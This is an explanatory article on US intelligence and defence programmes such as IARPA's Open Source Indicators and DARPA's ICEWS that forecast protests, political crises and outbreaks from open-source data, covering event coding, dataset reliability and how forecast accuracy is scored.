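# Forecasting protests, political crises and disease outbreaks from social media and other open sources: IARPA's Open Source Indicators and DARPA's programmes

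## What is forecast, from which data, and which agencies paid for it

Forecasting social events from open sources means using computers to predict events such as protests, political crises and disease outbreaks from material anyone can obtain, such as news reports, public posts, search counts and prices. US defence and intelligence agencies have paid for such work since the 1970s. The best-documented attempt is Open Source Indicators (OSI), which ran from 2012 to 2015. OSI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, though people often credit it to DARPA, the research agency of the Defense Department.

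On 3 March 2013 EMBERS, a system that a team led by Virginia Tech had built for OSI, issued forecast number 8691. It predicted that people from the education sector (teachers, students or parents) would protest over employment and wages on 10 March in Curitiba, the capital of the Brazilian state of Paraná, without violence. The probability was 1.00. People in the programme called such forecasts alerts or warnings.

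An alert forecasts a protest by one category of people in one town on one day. It has no field for crowd size, so alerts for thirty striking teachers and for a million marchers would look much the same. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) uses this alert as its worked example of scoring and pairs it with a real protest on 8 March in Matinhos, about 85 kilometres from Curitiba, where people from the education sector protested peacefully about housing. The alert had the right state, population and level of violence but the wrong date, town and reason, and it scored 3.09 out of 4 under OSI's rules. Claims that a system "predicted" a protest often refer to partial matches like this one.

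### The events and the data

Protests, flu waves and election results are population-level events, which means they involve what a large group of people does or undergoes, and no one person's actions decide them. Jason Matheny, the IARPA manager in charge of OSI, told prospective bidders in *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Proposers' Day Briefing* (2011) that the programme would not fund research on identifying or tracking specific individuals, or on events inside the United States.

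Civil unrest was the class with the most events. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a population-level event in which people protest against the government or another large organisation about specific policies, issues or situations. This definition is wide enough that a strike against a private company normally counts, because it can disrupt daily life until the government has to step in. Crime for private gain, such as a gang stopping buses to extort money from their owners, does not count, but a march by residents over the government's failure to control the gang does.

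A domestic political crisis is larger and less clearly defined than a protest. The term comes from ICEWS, DARPA's crisis forecasting programme, and covers serious opposition to a government that stops short of rebellion, such as a power struggle with disruptive strikes and street clashes. ICEWS typically forecast these crises by country and month, while an EMBERS alert was for a particular city and day.

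In this field, open source data are data that anyone can get without privileged access, though not always for free. EMBERS took a processed Twitter feed from a company called Datasift, and Matheny said in a briefing that IARPA might buy core data sets for all the teams. Sources include news sites, blogs and tweets. EMBERS also used less obvious ones, including cancelled restaurant bookings, exchange rates, satellite weather data and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

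IARPA's call for proposals, *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Program* (2011), explains why forecasters might look at data such as restaurant bookings. Large events often come before or after changes in how whole populations communicate, consume and move about, and some of those changes leave traces in public data. Each trace is weak and full of error. Matheny bet that the errors would cancel out if a system combined enough sources, so that a shallow reading of a lot of material would work better than a close reading of a little.

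Robert Albro, an anthropologist who studies Latin American social movements, was unconvinced. "Just because data are available doesn't make them good," he told Sharon Weinberger for an October 2011 report in *Nature* (Weinberger, in *U.S. Spy Agency to Use Twitter to Forecast Unrest*). His objection holds even when many sources are combined, because combining them removes errors that are independent of one another but doesn't correct for people missing from every source.

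### Forecasting, detecting, and how to tell whether it worked

OSI paid for both forecasting events before they happened and detecting events that had already begun. Its rules did not separate the two clearly, because the programme measured lead time from the delivery of an alert to the first news report of the event, whether or not the event had already happened. Alert 8691, for example, came five days before the protest but had a lead time of six days.

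Matheny's briefing gives the example of an invented flu outbreak that starts on 3 November 2011 and is first reported by an authoritative source on 11 November. A warning sent on 9 November, six days into the outbreak, gets a perfect quality score and credit for a two-day lead. Such a warning detects an event that has already begun. This may still be very useful for a disease, since an outbreak can last for weeks, but it is much less useful for a one-day march that has already ended.

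Even a correct forecast may involve less foresight than the word suggests, because the event may already have been announced. *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* (Compton, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that on 5 March detected a march about the state oil company Pemex, planned for 18 March in Mexico City. The system found Twitter posts that mentioned the coming date. Thirteen days' notice could be valuable to an embassy or a shipping company. The difficulty lay in finding and reading an announcement among millions of posts, not in working out what a discontented population would do next.

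Precision and recall measure how well a system did, and a third figure shows how impressive that result is. Suppose that newspapers report 100 protests in a country in one month, and a system sends 80 alerts, 60 of which match a different protest each. Its precision, the share of alerts that match a real event, is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. Its recall, the share of real events that some alert matched, is 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent.

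It is easy to raise precision at the expense of recall, or recall at the expense of precision. A system that issued one very safe alert a month could have perfect precision and a recall of 1 per cent. If it issued an alert for every town on every day, it would catch nearly every event, but most of its alerts would be wrong. DARPA notes in a 2026 call for proposals that a model can have high precision and still miss many true events.

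The third number is the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen. Suppose that about 50 of the country's 100 monthly protests usually take place in the capital. Someone using no social media data could send 50 alerts for the capital, spread over the month, and 45 of them might match protests. That would give a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 45 per cent. The system in the example sent 30 more alerts than this and gained only 15 more matches, which is much less impressive than its total of 60. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared EMBERS with a base-rate model, which generated alerts from the rate of events over the previous three months.

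### Two agencies and fifty years of programmes

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, develops technology for the armed forces. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. According to ODNI's launch notice, *IARPA Announces New Research Program* (2011), the OSI programme was meant to help intelligence analysts anticipate significant events.

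OSI was an IARPA programme, separate from DARPA's ICEWS. Matheny's briefing lists ICEWS as DARPA's, among existing work on forecasting pre-defined events. The two are easy to confuse because the agencies' names differ by one letter and EMBERS used ICEWS event records, structured lines recording who did what to whom, as one of its inputs. IARPA's web page for the programme, *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*, also links to press articles with headlines such as "Can the Military Make a Prediction Machine?"

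The main programmes, in order:

- **1970s.** ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972, sponsored research on warning of international crises. The first political event data came out of this period, primarily as a means of forecasting conflict between states, according to Schrodt (2015), in *Event data in forecasting models*.
- **2007.** DARPA began ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, to forecast rebellions, insurgencies and other crises country by country.
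- **April 2012 to April 2015.** IARPA ran OSI.
- **2014 to 2015.** DARPA held a contest to forecast the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in the Americas.
- **From 2015.** IARPA turned to secret data with a programme called Mercury, which aimed to forecast events from foreign signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other signals. IARPA released the call for proposals on 11 June 2015.
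- **2026.** DARPA invited proposals, with a deadline of 19 August, for forecasting from radio, local news and messaging channels in regions where little reaches the open web.

IARPA planned to run its Mercury programme from January 2016 to January 2019. The programme's description, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts Mercury Program funding opportunity*, starts from the premise that public data can "accurately forecast societal events" and cites ICEWS and OSI as examples. This is some evidence that IARPA thought OSI had forecast events accurately.

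### What the Arab Spring had to do with it

Matheny briefed bidders on 3 August 2011, less than six months after mass protests had forced Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, from office. The briefing does not mention the Arab Spring, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who won one of the contracts, open their account of EMBERS with the questions analysts had been asking since the upheaval in Egypt: whether anyone could have anticipated it, whether there had been precursors, and why it happened in one country and not another.

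The uprisings made a system like OSI look both necessary and possible. Rulers who had held power for decades fell within weeks, the kind of surprise that intelligence agencies are meant to prevent. Some of the organising had also taken place in public. Compton and colleagues credit Twitter with a central role in the protests of 2011. If they are right, part of the warning was public, but there was no way to read it quickly enough.

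IARPA wanted forecasts of specific events rather than broad trends such as the next Arab Spring. Kalev Leetaru, a computer scientist on one of the bidding teams, told Weinberger that he had asked whether the agency would consider work on broad trends instead, and was told no. He compared this to a medical funder that drops every drug that only slows cancer and pays only for a miracle pill.

He complained that a riot next Wednesday is far harder to predict than growing discontent. That seems right, but IARPA had a good reason to ask for forecasts of events with a date and place. A forecast of growing instability is hard to prove wrong, while a scorer can check forecasts of specific events against the hundreds that occur each month. The drawback is that routine protests dominate the score, so a system can do well on hundreds of small strikes and marches and still miss the kind of upheaval that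 prompted the programme.

### How OSI worked

IARPA's stated aim was to "beat the news" by delivering a warning before the first report of an event appeared. By the third year it wanted an average lead of seven days, with precision and recall both at 80 per cent. The original targets included riots, mass violence, political crises, epidemics, economic trouble, shortages, large movements of refugees or migrants, and public reactions to natural disasters. The programme's later one-page summary, IARPA's *Automatically Anticipating and Detecting Significant Societal Events Using Publicly Available Data*, lists only civil unrest, foreign election results and disease outbreaks. EMBERS covered those three and domestic political crises.

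The main contractors were Virginia Tech, Raytheon BBN Technologies and HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, where Compton and several of his colleagues worked. Virginia Tech's share was more than $22 million, according to *Network Science*, a project page of the Discovery Analytics Center, the university group that led EMBERS. That money supported a team of eight universities and companies (Doyle, Katz and colleagues, 2014, *The EMBERS Architecture for Streaming Predictive Analytics*).

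The teams chose their own data and methods, but IARPA set the rules for delivering warnings. Each warning had to carry a time stamp, a probability and a description of the event by population, type, time and place. It also needed an audit trail listing the evidence behind it and the weight of each piece. The systems had to run without a "human in the loop". Experts on the region could help build and train a system, but once it was running they could not steer it or remove silly warnings before they went out.

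From November 2012, EMBERS emailed its alerts as it generated them. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, scored them. Its analysts compiled a monthly list of real events from newspapers, called the gold standard report, without the EMBERS team's involvement. This arrangement is the main reason to take OSI's results more seriously than most research on predicting unrest. The OSI teams had to make their forecasts before the events, whereas a researcher who looks back at a revolution already knows which country to study and which words to search for.

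IARPA chose to do the research in Latin America, where conditions were favourable. Matheny's reasons were practical ones: the region had a mix of countries with many events and countries with few, varied public data, and good reporting to check the forecasts against. Compton and colleagues add widespread use of Twitter, only two main languages and no government censorship. Few of those conditions held in the Arab states of 2011, so success in Brazil or Mexico would not by itself show that a system could have given warning of the uprising in Egypt. EMBERS expanded to seven countries in the Middle East and North Africa only in July 2014 (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*), nine months before OSI ended.

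## How news reports are turned into event records

Many computer forecasts of political crises, including those of ICEWS, are based on event records, lines of data that show who did what to whom. Mistakes in the records carry over into the forecasts.

Event coding is the work of turning news reports into these records. At first people did it by hand. According to Schrodt's *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (2023), the coders who read the *New York Times* for WEIS, one of the earliest datasets, included students and naval cadets. Computer programs began to take over in the 1990s.

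### One sentence, step by step

*Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) uses the example sentence "Hindu nationalists rioted against Muslim shops in Delhi last week." A traditional coding program starts by splitting it into a subject ("Hindu nationalists"), a verb ("rioted") and an object ("Muslim shops"). Because the program reads each sentence separately, it may record the same riot twice if the next sentence says that a mob burned three stores.

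This step can also lose information. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, *Science*, 2016) gives the example "Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad". The record would be "US government, disapprove, Russian government", which is correct but leaves out Syria.

The coder then looks up the verb in a dictionary that links phrases to action codes. ICEWS uses codes based on CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), as does GDELT, a public, fully automated database of events from world news. CAMEO has more than 250 codes and classifies a riot as a violent form of protest. "Rioted" is easy to look up, but the meaning of "rolled into town" depends on whether the subject is "an aid convoy" or "an armored column". Some events have no entry. Halterman and colleagues report that the open-source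 CAMEO dictionaries contained no phrases for roadside bombings or sexual assaults.

The subject and object also need codes, usually for a country and a role such as government, military or civilian. For these, the dictionary has to list every name that matters. If it lists only "Barack Obama", the coder will miss "President Obama", and someone has to update the list whenever an official leaves office. "Muslim shops" is hard to code because it names property rather than a person or an organisation.

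The action code also determines a score on the Goldstein scale, which runs from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. The standard table gives each type of action a fixed score, such as −2 for expressing disapproval and −7.5 for a riot, so a riot by twenty people gets the same score as one by twenty thousand.

Older systems generally used an article's publication date as the date of the event. If the article described a riot "last week", the recorded date would be several days late. Articles also often end with background on earlier events, so a story about the anniversary of a riot could produce a record of a new one.

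The coder finds the place by looking up "Delhi" in a gazetteer, a list of place names with coordinates. There are also towns called Delhi in New York State and Ontario, so it has to choose. Other articles mention only a region in the first sentence and name the town later. Halterman and colleagues tested their newer coder on short descriptions of political violence in Pakistan. By the counts in their results table, it chose the right province for about 6,600 of 11,000 events, or 60 per cent. That error rate is high for forecasting events in a particular city.

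The last step is to remove duplicates, since several newspapers may report the same riot over several days. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) describes a dataset about Colombia in which hand-checking showed that 734 articles, 24.2 per cent of the total, covered just 189 events. Each of the other articles described a different event, so counting articles would have overstated the number of events by about a fifth.

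Many datasets were built without removing duplicates. Wang and colleagues note that ICEWS and GDELT were not designed to remove them, and that researchers sometimes used repetition as a sign that an event was important. Repetition may be a good measure of press attention, but it makes the number of records a poor count of events.

### How accurate the dictionary coders were

TABARI, a dictionary coder from the early 2000s, was widely used. Lockheed Martin, the defence company that maintained ICEWS, extended it into a program called JABARI. Work on the two programs raised precision from about 50 per cent to over 70 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for human coders. ICEWS later moved to ACCENT, a proprietary coder from Raytheon BBN.

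In 2013 the political scientist Michael Ward reported a similar figure for ICEWS in Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*. He wrote that ICEWS was about 75 per cent accurate in identifying events that trained human coders accepted as correct. Halterman and colleagues estimate that well-trained human coders working at a sustained rate are themselves only 70 to 80 per cent accurate.

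The dictionary coders had a bigger problem with recall. Halterman and colleagues cite a comparison with hand-coded events in Nigeria, in which Phoenix, a dictionary-based dataset, contained 0 to 30 per cent of the events, depending on their type. They add that, as of 2023, nobody knew how many events ICEWS missed.

Adding phrases improves recall but is slow. Fifteen Arabic-speaking students spent a total of 750 hours translating 9,000 phrases from the English CAMEO dictionary. The time this takes helps explain why researchers relied so heavily on English-language news.

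GDELT also used dictionaries. Its creator, Kalev Leetaru, had objected to IARPA's demand for forecasts of specific events. According to Ward, ICEWS was meant to produce a chronology of what had actually happened, while GDELT was meant to catalogue every media report of an event. He found that GDELT substantially overstated the number of events and that ICEWS missed some.

### The 2016 comparison

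Wang and colleagues carried out the best-known test of these data. They first checked whether four datasets that record protests agreed with one another:

- ICEWS and GDELT, which were fully automated.
- The gold standard report (GSR), MITRE's hand-made list of events in Latin America.
- SPEED, a global dataset from the University of Illinois that combined human and automated coding.

One of the four authors, Naren Ramakrishnan, had worked on EMBERS, and IARPA paid for part of the research.

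The datasets agreed poorly. A correlation of 1 means that two series of protest counts rose and fell exactly together, and a correlation near 0 means that they had little relationship.

| Datasets compared | Agreement on protests |
|---|---|
| GDELT and GSR | average correlation of 0.222 |
| ICEWS and GSR | average correlation of 0.229 |
| ICEWS and GDELT | average correlation of 0.317 |
| SPEED and GDELT | both recorded a protest on the same day 17.2% of the time |
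| SPEED and ICEWS | 10.3% of events matched |

A correlation of 0.222 means that one series accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Some disagreement is reasonable because the datasets had different purposes. Lockheed Martin's ICEWS was meant to capture strategic interactions, often between states, while MITRE's analysts looked for local events. Even so, a researcher who switched from one dataset to another would see a very different history of protest in the same country.

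The datasets agreed more closely on weekly or monthly counts of protests than on daily ones. They also agreed more closely during big surges, such as the one in Venezuela in early 2014, and for countries that the Western press covers more often, such as Brazil. Dating errors probably explain part of the improvement over longer periods, because a protest dated Monday in one dataset and Tuesday in another is a mismatch by day but usually not by week. Event records are therefore a better basis for forecasts by country and month, like those of ICEWS, than for forecasts about one city on one day.

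The second test was whether the records referred to real protests. GDELT publishes a web link for most of its records, so the researchers could look at the articles. Of 431,549 protest records up to July 2014, 344,481 had a working link. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 that seemed very likely to be about protests. A machine-learning classifier identified only 49.5 per cent of these as describing actual protests, roughly in line with a hand check of 1,000 records.

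The authors concluded that only 21 per cent of GDELT's valid links pointed to a true protest. The figures printed in the article give a lower share, about 16 per cent (49.5 per cent of 113,932, divided by 344,481). Some of the other links led to another report of a protest that the authors had already counted, and some to an article about a planned protest. Anyone who used the raw number of GDELT records as a count of protests would have overestimated their number several times over.

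ICEWS did better, with about 80 per cent of the records that passed the keyword filter describing protests. The closest figure for GDELT is 49.5 per cent, since the 21 per cent also reflects the records that the filters removed. According to the article, duplicates made up less than 20 per cent of the events recorded in ICEWS. Tests of the other 19 categories of event found similar problems in both datasets.

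### How new sources create false rises

GDELT also kept adding sources, which can mislead a forecaster even if every record is correct. Suppose a country has exactly 100 protests every month, and a coder reading 50 newspapers makes 80 records of them. The operators then add 50 local papers, and the coder now makes 150 records a month. Unrest would appear to nearly double in a forecasting model's data, even though the number of protests has not changed.

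Researchers can correct for added newspapers by dividing the number of protest records by the total number of records, provided the new papers cover the same mix of news as the old ones. If the new papers mostly report local strikes, the share of protests will still rise. Correcting for this requires knowing which sources joined and when, and Wang and colleagues complain that GDELT had not been entirely transparent about this. ICEWS had kept a more consistent set of sources, and in Ward's comparison its number of events stayed fairly stable even as it processed more news stories.

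Changes to the coding rules can have a similar effect. GDELT Cloud, a commercial service, has been coding events from GDELT's stream of articles since 1 March 2026. Late in the year it stopped using code 046 for newly coded talks that settle nothing. According to its release notes, the new coding was better in 37 of the 42 test cases where it made a difference (GDELT Cloud, 2026). But older events kept their codes, so a chart of code 046 would show a fall in negotiations caused only by the new rule.

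### POLECAT replaces the dictionaries

The public ICEWS dataset ends in March 2023. POLECAT, sponsored by the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, replaced it. POLECAT's coder learned from examples and did not need a dictionary of phrases. Schrodt says its developers used 250 to 500 training examples per category. Developing the coder took about seven months, compared with about four years for each of the main dictionary coders.

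POLECAT uses a simpler scheme called PLOVER, which has 16 main categories, such as PROTEST, THREATEN and AID. A record can also include a "mode" (how something happened) and a "context" (roughly why). A hunger strike over corruption would have PROTEST as its category, hunger strike as its mode and corruption as its context.

The coder processes the beginning of the article as one piece, up to about 1,000 characters, and identifies which categories of event it describes. To extract the details, it runs a series of questions through a language model trained to pick out answers from a text. For the Delhi sentence, the first questions are who rioted and who was the target. The coder then inserts the answers into new questions, such as "Who did Hindu nationalists riot against?" It adds up the model's confidence scores for each phrase and assigns each role the phrase that fits best, so "Muslim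 shops" is recorded as the target and not the rioter.

The developers measured this step with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 only if both are perfect. The model scored 0.86 for actors, 0.73 for targets and 0.91 for locations. POLECAT also estimates the date of the event, so it would place the Delhi riot in the week before the article appeared.

Dictionary coders miss events when the wording is unfamiliar. POLECAT, which uses a newer method, tends instead to record events that the news reports don't describe. Schrodt, one of its developers, said in 2023 that it produced too many false positives. It also deleted sentences saying that something did not happen, so it could miss political events such as a government's announcement that it "will not sign the treaty".

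Many POLECAT records are also incomplete. In *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*, Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara (2026) started with 2.23 million records and had about 556,000 left after removing those with no actor and those with one actor and no target. Not all the removed records were faulty, since PLOVER allows some events to have no target. But *Integrate Temporal Graph Learning into LLM-based Temporal Knowledge Graph Model* (2025) also reports failed extractions and missing information in POLECAT, as well as duplicates that had to be removed.

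Dell'Orto and Kommandeur (2026) report in *GENOME* that updates to POLECAT stopped in 2024. The data that Ahrabian and colleagues used run to July of that year. The catalogue entry for the *POLECAT Documentation* still describes a database with hourly updates and weekly releases, drawn from more than a thousand sources in seven languages.

Another automated source, Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space Data & Forecasts*, has also closed. It used news reports to track the repression of civil society. It lost its US government funding in February 2025, and its data end in November 2024. A forecasting system that depends on one of these datasets can stop working for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

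### What language models have fixed

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies developed GENOME to fill the gap that POLECAT left. It uses large language models to extract events from newswire articles and sort them into PLOVER's 16 categories. The first release (HCSS Data Lab, *GENOME*) covers only February to June 2024, but the centre has announced a continuously updated public version.

Language models can take in a whole article, which largely solves the problem of reading each sentence alone. GENOME also adds a "third party" to each record, so the record of Kerry's complaint would have a place for Syria. It dates events by when they happened, which should reduce how often old events appear as new ones.

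The system deals with duplicates in two steps. First, the model picks one core event from each article, which keeps one article from producing several records of the same riot but loses any other event it reports. The system then compares records from different articles by their summaries, actors, event types and locations, and merges those that are similar enough. The threshold is hard to choose, because a strict one leaves duplicates and a loose one may merge two separate marches held by the same union in one week.

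Small models, at least, still have difficulty choosing the right category. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike. The correct code is THREATEN if he announces the strike, PROTEST if he carries it out, and YIELD if he ends it after negotiations. A coder that relies only on the words "hunger strike" will get two of the three wrong. Wang and colleagues found a similar fault in GDELT, which recorded planned protests as actual ones.

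He and colleagues gave four language models texts in which the two parties were already marked and asked them to choose among 15 categories. Given only the category names, the models had an average F1 of 0.457, about the same as a dictionary coder's 0.463. Detailed definitions and examples raised this to 0.633. A specialised system with hand-written rules for cases like the hunger strike reached 0.824.

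The models' answers also depended on the order in which the instructions listed the categories, which should not matter. Reversing the order changed 21.2 per cent of the answers, although overall accuracy stayed almost the same. Total counts might be little affected, but anyone studying individual events would get different data. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the much larger leading models of 2026 can do.

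*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) tested language models on more of the process, including discarding irrelevant articles and grouping those about the same event. The models did better than older automated methods but were less reliable than experts. They were more useful as assistants because they saved the experts time.

More accurate coding does not solve the problem of changing sources. Even a perfect coder would show a false rise in events if it were given more newspapers. Some new methods could make this worse. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to search its own knowledge and the web for events between countries since 1960, then assign CAMEO codes and Goldstein scores. The model can adjust a score to the severity of the event, which the old fixed table did not allow. But there is no fixed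 list of sources, so it is hard to tell whether a period with more events was busier or just better documented online.

GENOME avoids this by using a single newswire provider. As a result, it covers only English-language news with a Western bias, whereas POLECAT covers seven languages.

Wang and colleagues also asked for a shared, partly hand-coded collection of articles that anyone could use to test a coder. Halterman and colleagues were still asking for something similar in 2023. The HCSS Data Lab acknowledges that GENOME has no hand-coded standard either. GENOME's creators compared it with POLECAT and found close agreement on conflict events, but this is only weak evidence that GENOME's records are correct, because POLECAT produces too many false positives.

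## How DARPA's ICEWS forecast national crises

ICEWS used event records to forecast serious political trouble, one country and one month at a time. *DARPA program to develop computer system to forecast wars* (Keller, 2007) reports that DARPA asked companies in February 2007 for ideas on how to build the system. The agency wanted the system to help military commanders decide where to put resources to limit a crisis.

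### Five kinds of crisis in 29 countries

The best account of the task is *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012), by a Duke University team that built some of the models. It lists 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area, each with more than 500,000 people. They ranged from China, India and Russia to Fiji and Comoros, and together held about half the world's population. For each country, the models estimated the probability of each of five kinds of crisis in every month since 1997 and in each of the next three months.

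Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, define the five kinds:

- Rebellion: organised, violent and well-armed opposition that seeks autonomy or independence from the central government.
- Insurgency: organised opposition that aims to overthrow the central government.
- Ethnic or religious violence: violence between groups that is not aimed specifically at the government.
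- Domestic political crisis: serious opposition short of rebellion or insurgency.
- International crisis: conflict between states, or between a state and a group based abroad, or tension that could lead to it, with at least 1,000 ground troops deployed across a border.

The dataset lists whether each kind of crisis was going on in a given country and month. It therefore counts the first month of a rebellion the same as the hundredth, although only the first would be a surprise. Much of the disagreement over how well ICEWS worked stems from this way of counting.

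### Money and models

According to slides from Parus Analytics, a consultancy that works on political event data, ICEWS was the largest quantitative project on conflict since the 1970s, and DARPA budgeted $40 million for it from 2007 to 2011. The project aimed to forecast instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy, whereas the Duke forecasts were made only three months ahead.

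Lockheed Martin coordinated the universities and small companies that did the work. By the third phase they had data up to the end of 2010, and staff at the Pacific and Southern commands tested the system in 2010 and 2011.

Lockheed Martin's *ICEWS Publications* shows that the teams used very different methods. Duke built statistical models, which look for patterns in past data. Lustick Consulting built VirThai, an agent-based model of Thailand in which many software "agents" stand for people or groups and change their loyalties according to rules. The modeller runs the model repeatedly and counts how often a crisis develops. Another company, Innovative Decisions, built a network that combined the different models' forecasts into one.

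Sean O'Brien, who managed ICEWS at DARPA, reported in 2010 that the combined forecasts did better than any single approach, according to *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* (Tikuisis, Carment and Samy, 2012).

### How the rebellion model worked

The Duke team's model of rebellion is based on the idea that angry words between a government and its opposition sometimes lead to violence, depending on who is shut out of power. The team used the event records to count how often each side made demands of the other, disapproved of it, rejected it or threatened it. It then sorted countries by the number of ethnic groups excluded from power: none, one or two, or three or more.

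The model adds up a score, s, for each country and month and converts it into a probability:

s = a + b × G + c × O + other factors

probability of rebellion = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

G is the number of hostile statements by the government about the opposition, and O is the number by the opposition about the government. The second formula turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a score of −3 gives about 5 per cent.

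This is a multilevel model because a, b and c can differ between the three sets of countries. An ordinary logistic model would give a threat the same effect everywhere. The Duke team's estimates, from monthly data for 2001 to 2008, were:

| Ethnic groups excluded from power | Baseline (a) | Effect of each government statement (b) | Effect of each opposition statement (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
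| One or two | 3.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Three or more | 4.95 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

If a country with one excluded group has a 5 per cent chance of rebellion and its government makes ten more hostile statements a month, the score rises by 1.7 and the probability to about 22 per cent. In a country with no excluded groups, the same increase in statements would slightly lower a 5 per cent probability.

The team had expected rebellion to be most likely where only a few groups were excluded, because many groups would find it hard to coordinate. The estimates only partly support this. Hostile statements raised the risk of rebellion most in countries with one or two excluded groups, but countries with three or more had a higher baseline risk. Other things being equal, the risk is higher in countries with one or two excluded groups only once each side makes about ten hostile statements a month.

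The "other factors" include national income, elections, limits on the leader's power and rebellions in neighbouring countries. All the inputs except how near an election was were three months old, so the model could forecast three months ahead.

Richer countries had fewer rebellions. Being close to an election made almost no difference, although the team had included it with Kenya's post-election violence in mind. But countries with elected leaders had more rebellions than those with hereditary or appointed rulers. Ward and colleagues suggest that groups that lose elections may turn to violence.

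The oddest result was that rebellions in neighbouring countries lowered a country's estimated risk of rebellion. The team suggested that foreign backers may be able to support only one rebellion at a time, or that nearby governments may become more repressive. It also accepted that the pattern might be specific to the region. In the team's insurgency model, insurgencies in nearby countries raised the risk. A model can forecast well using a factor nobody can explain, so these estimates are poor evidence of what causes rebellions.

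### How well the Duke models did

The team tested its models "out of sample", on months it had not used to estimate them, and reported the AUC (area under the curve) and the Brier score. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen month with a crisis than to a randomly chosen month without one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none), so lower is better.

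| Crisis | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Insurgency | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Ethnic violence | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Domestic crisis | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| International crisis | 0.98 | 0.03 |

These very good scores are easier to get than they look. Crises often last for years, so a model can rank months well by giving high probabilities to countries already in trouble. A low Brier score may also reflect how rare crises are. If rebellions were under way in 9 per cent of months, forecasting 9 per cent for every country every month would also score 0.08.

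The team also saw that researchers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on the test months are in effect fitting it to those months too. So it used its finished insurgency model to make forecasts for January to March 2011, with data that arrived only after the modelling was done.

The model ranked the Philippines first of 25 countries, with an insurgency probability of 0.996, followed by India (0.487), Bangladesh (0.481), Laos (0.473), Indonesia (0.347) and Nepal (0.198). The other 19 were all below 0.05. Only the top two, the Philippines and India, had insurgencies by ICEWS's definition.

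Turning this ranking into warnings is harder. If analysts had issued a warning for every country above 0.5, they would have caught the insurgency in the Philippines but missed the one in India. With a threshold of 0.4, they would have caught both but also issued false warnings for Bangladesh and Laos, for a precision of 50 per cent. Both insurgencies were also long-running Maoist campaigns that any analyst of the region could have named without a model.

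Ward and colleagues count Nepal as the only real false alarm, because Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia did have some insurgent events. This count is generous, since the model was supposed to forecast whether there would be an insurgency. The one miss they counted, in Cambodia, may have been a coding error. They suspected that the record concerned fighting between Cambodian and Thai soldiers near the Preah Vihear temple.

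The team also combined the five forecasts into the probability of a crisis of any kind. If each of the five has a probability of 25 per cent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent. This calculation assumes that the crises are independent, and the team found that it generally predicted too many crises.

### What "80 per cent accurate" means

Lockheed Martin's product page, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, gives an overall accuracy of "more than 80 percent" for the system's forecasts and more than 90 per cent for its forecasting component, iCAST. Accuracy here normally means the share of all forecasts that are correct, including forecasts that nothing will happen, so it is almost meaningless for rare events.

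Suppose the 29 countries have 10 months of crisis between them in one year. The other 338 of the 348 country-months (29 × 12) are calm, so someone who always forecast "no crisis" would be right 97 per cent of the time but would catch none of the crises. Now suppose a model issues 20 warnings and 7 of them are correct. It misses 3 crisis months and wrongly flags 13 calm ones, so its accuracy is only 95 per cent, but it is more useful because it catches the other 7 crisis months.

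| | Always "no crisis" | Model with 20 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% |
| Precision | none (no warnings) | 35% |
| Recall | 0% | 70% |

This happens with real data too. Tikuisis and colleagues, from Canada's defence research agency and Carleton University, tried to forecast crises in half-month periods from event data and slow-changing features of each country. In their main test on 21 countries, 38 of 1,711 periods contained a crisis. The model issued two warnings, one of them correct, so its recall was 2.6 per cent. Its accuracy was 97.8 per cent, exactly the accuracy of forecasting "no crisis" every time.

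They then applied the model to four other countries and it forecast no crises in any of them. It was therefore 100 per cent accurate in Bolivia and Pakistan, where none occurred, but missed all nine crisis periods in Guinea-Bissau and Sri Lanka. The researchers judged the method not good enough for practical use. Machine-coded event data did not improve their model, although the data were incomplete for nine of the 25 countries. Parus Analytics, by contrast, calls such data the core of accurate forecasting in ICEWS.

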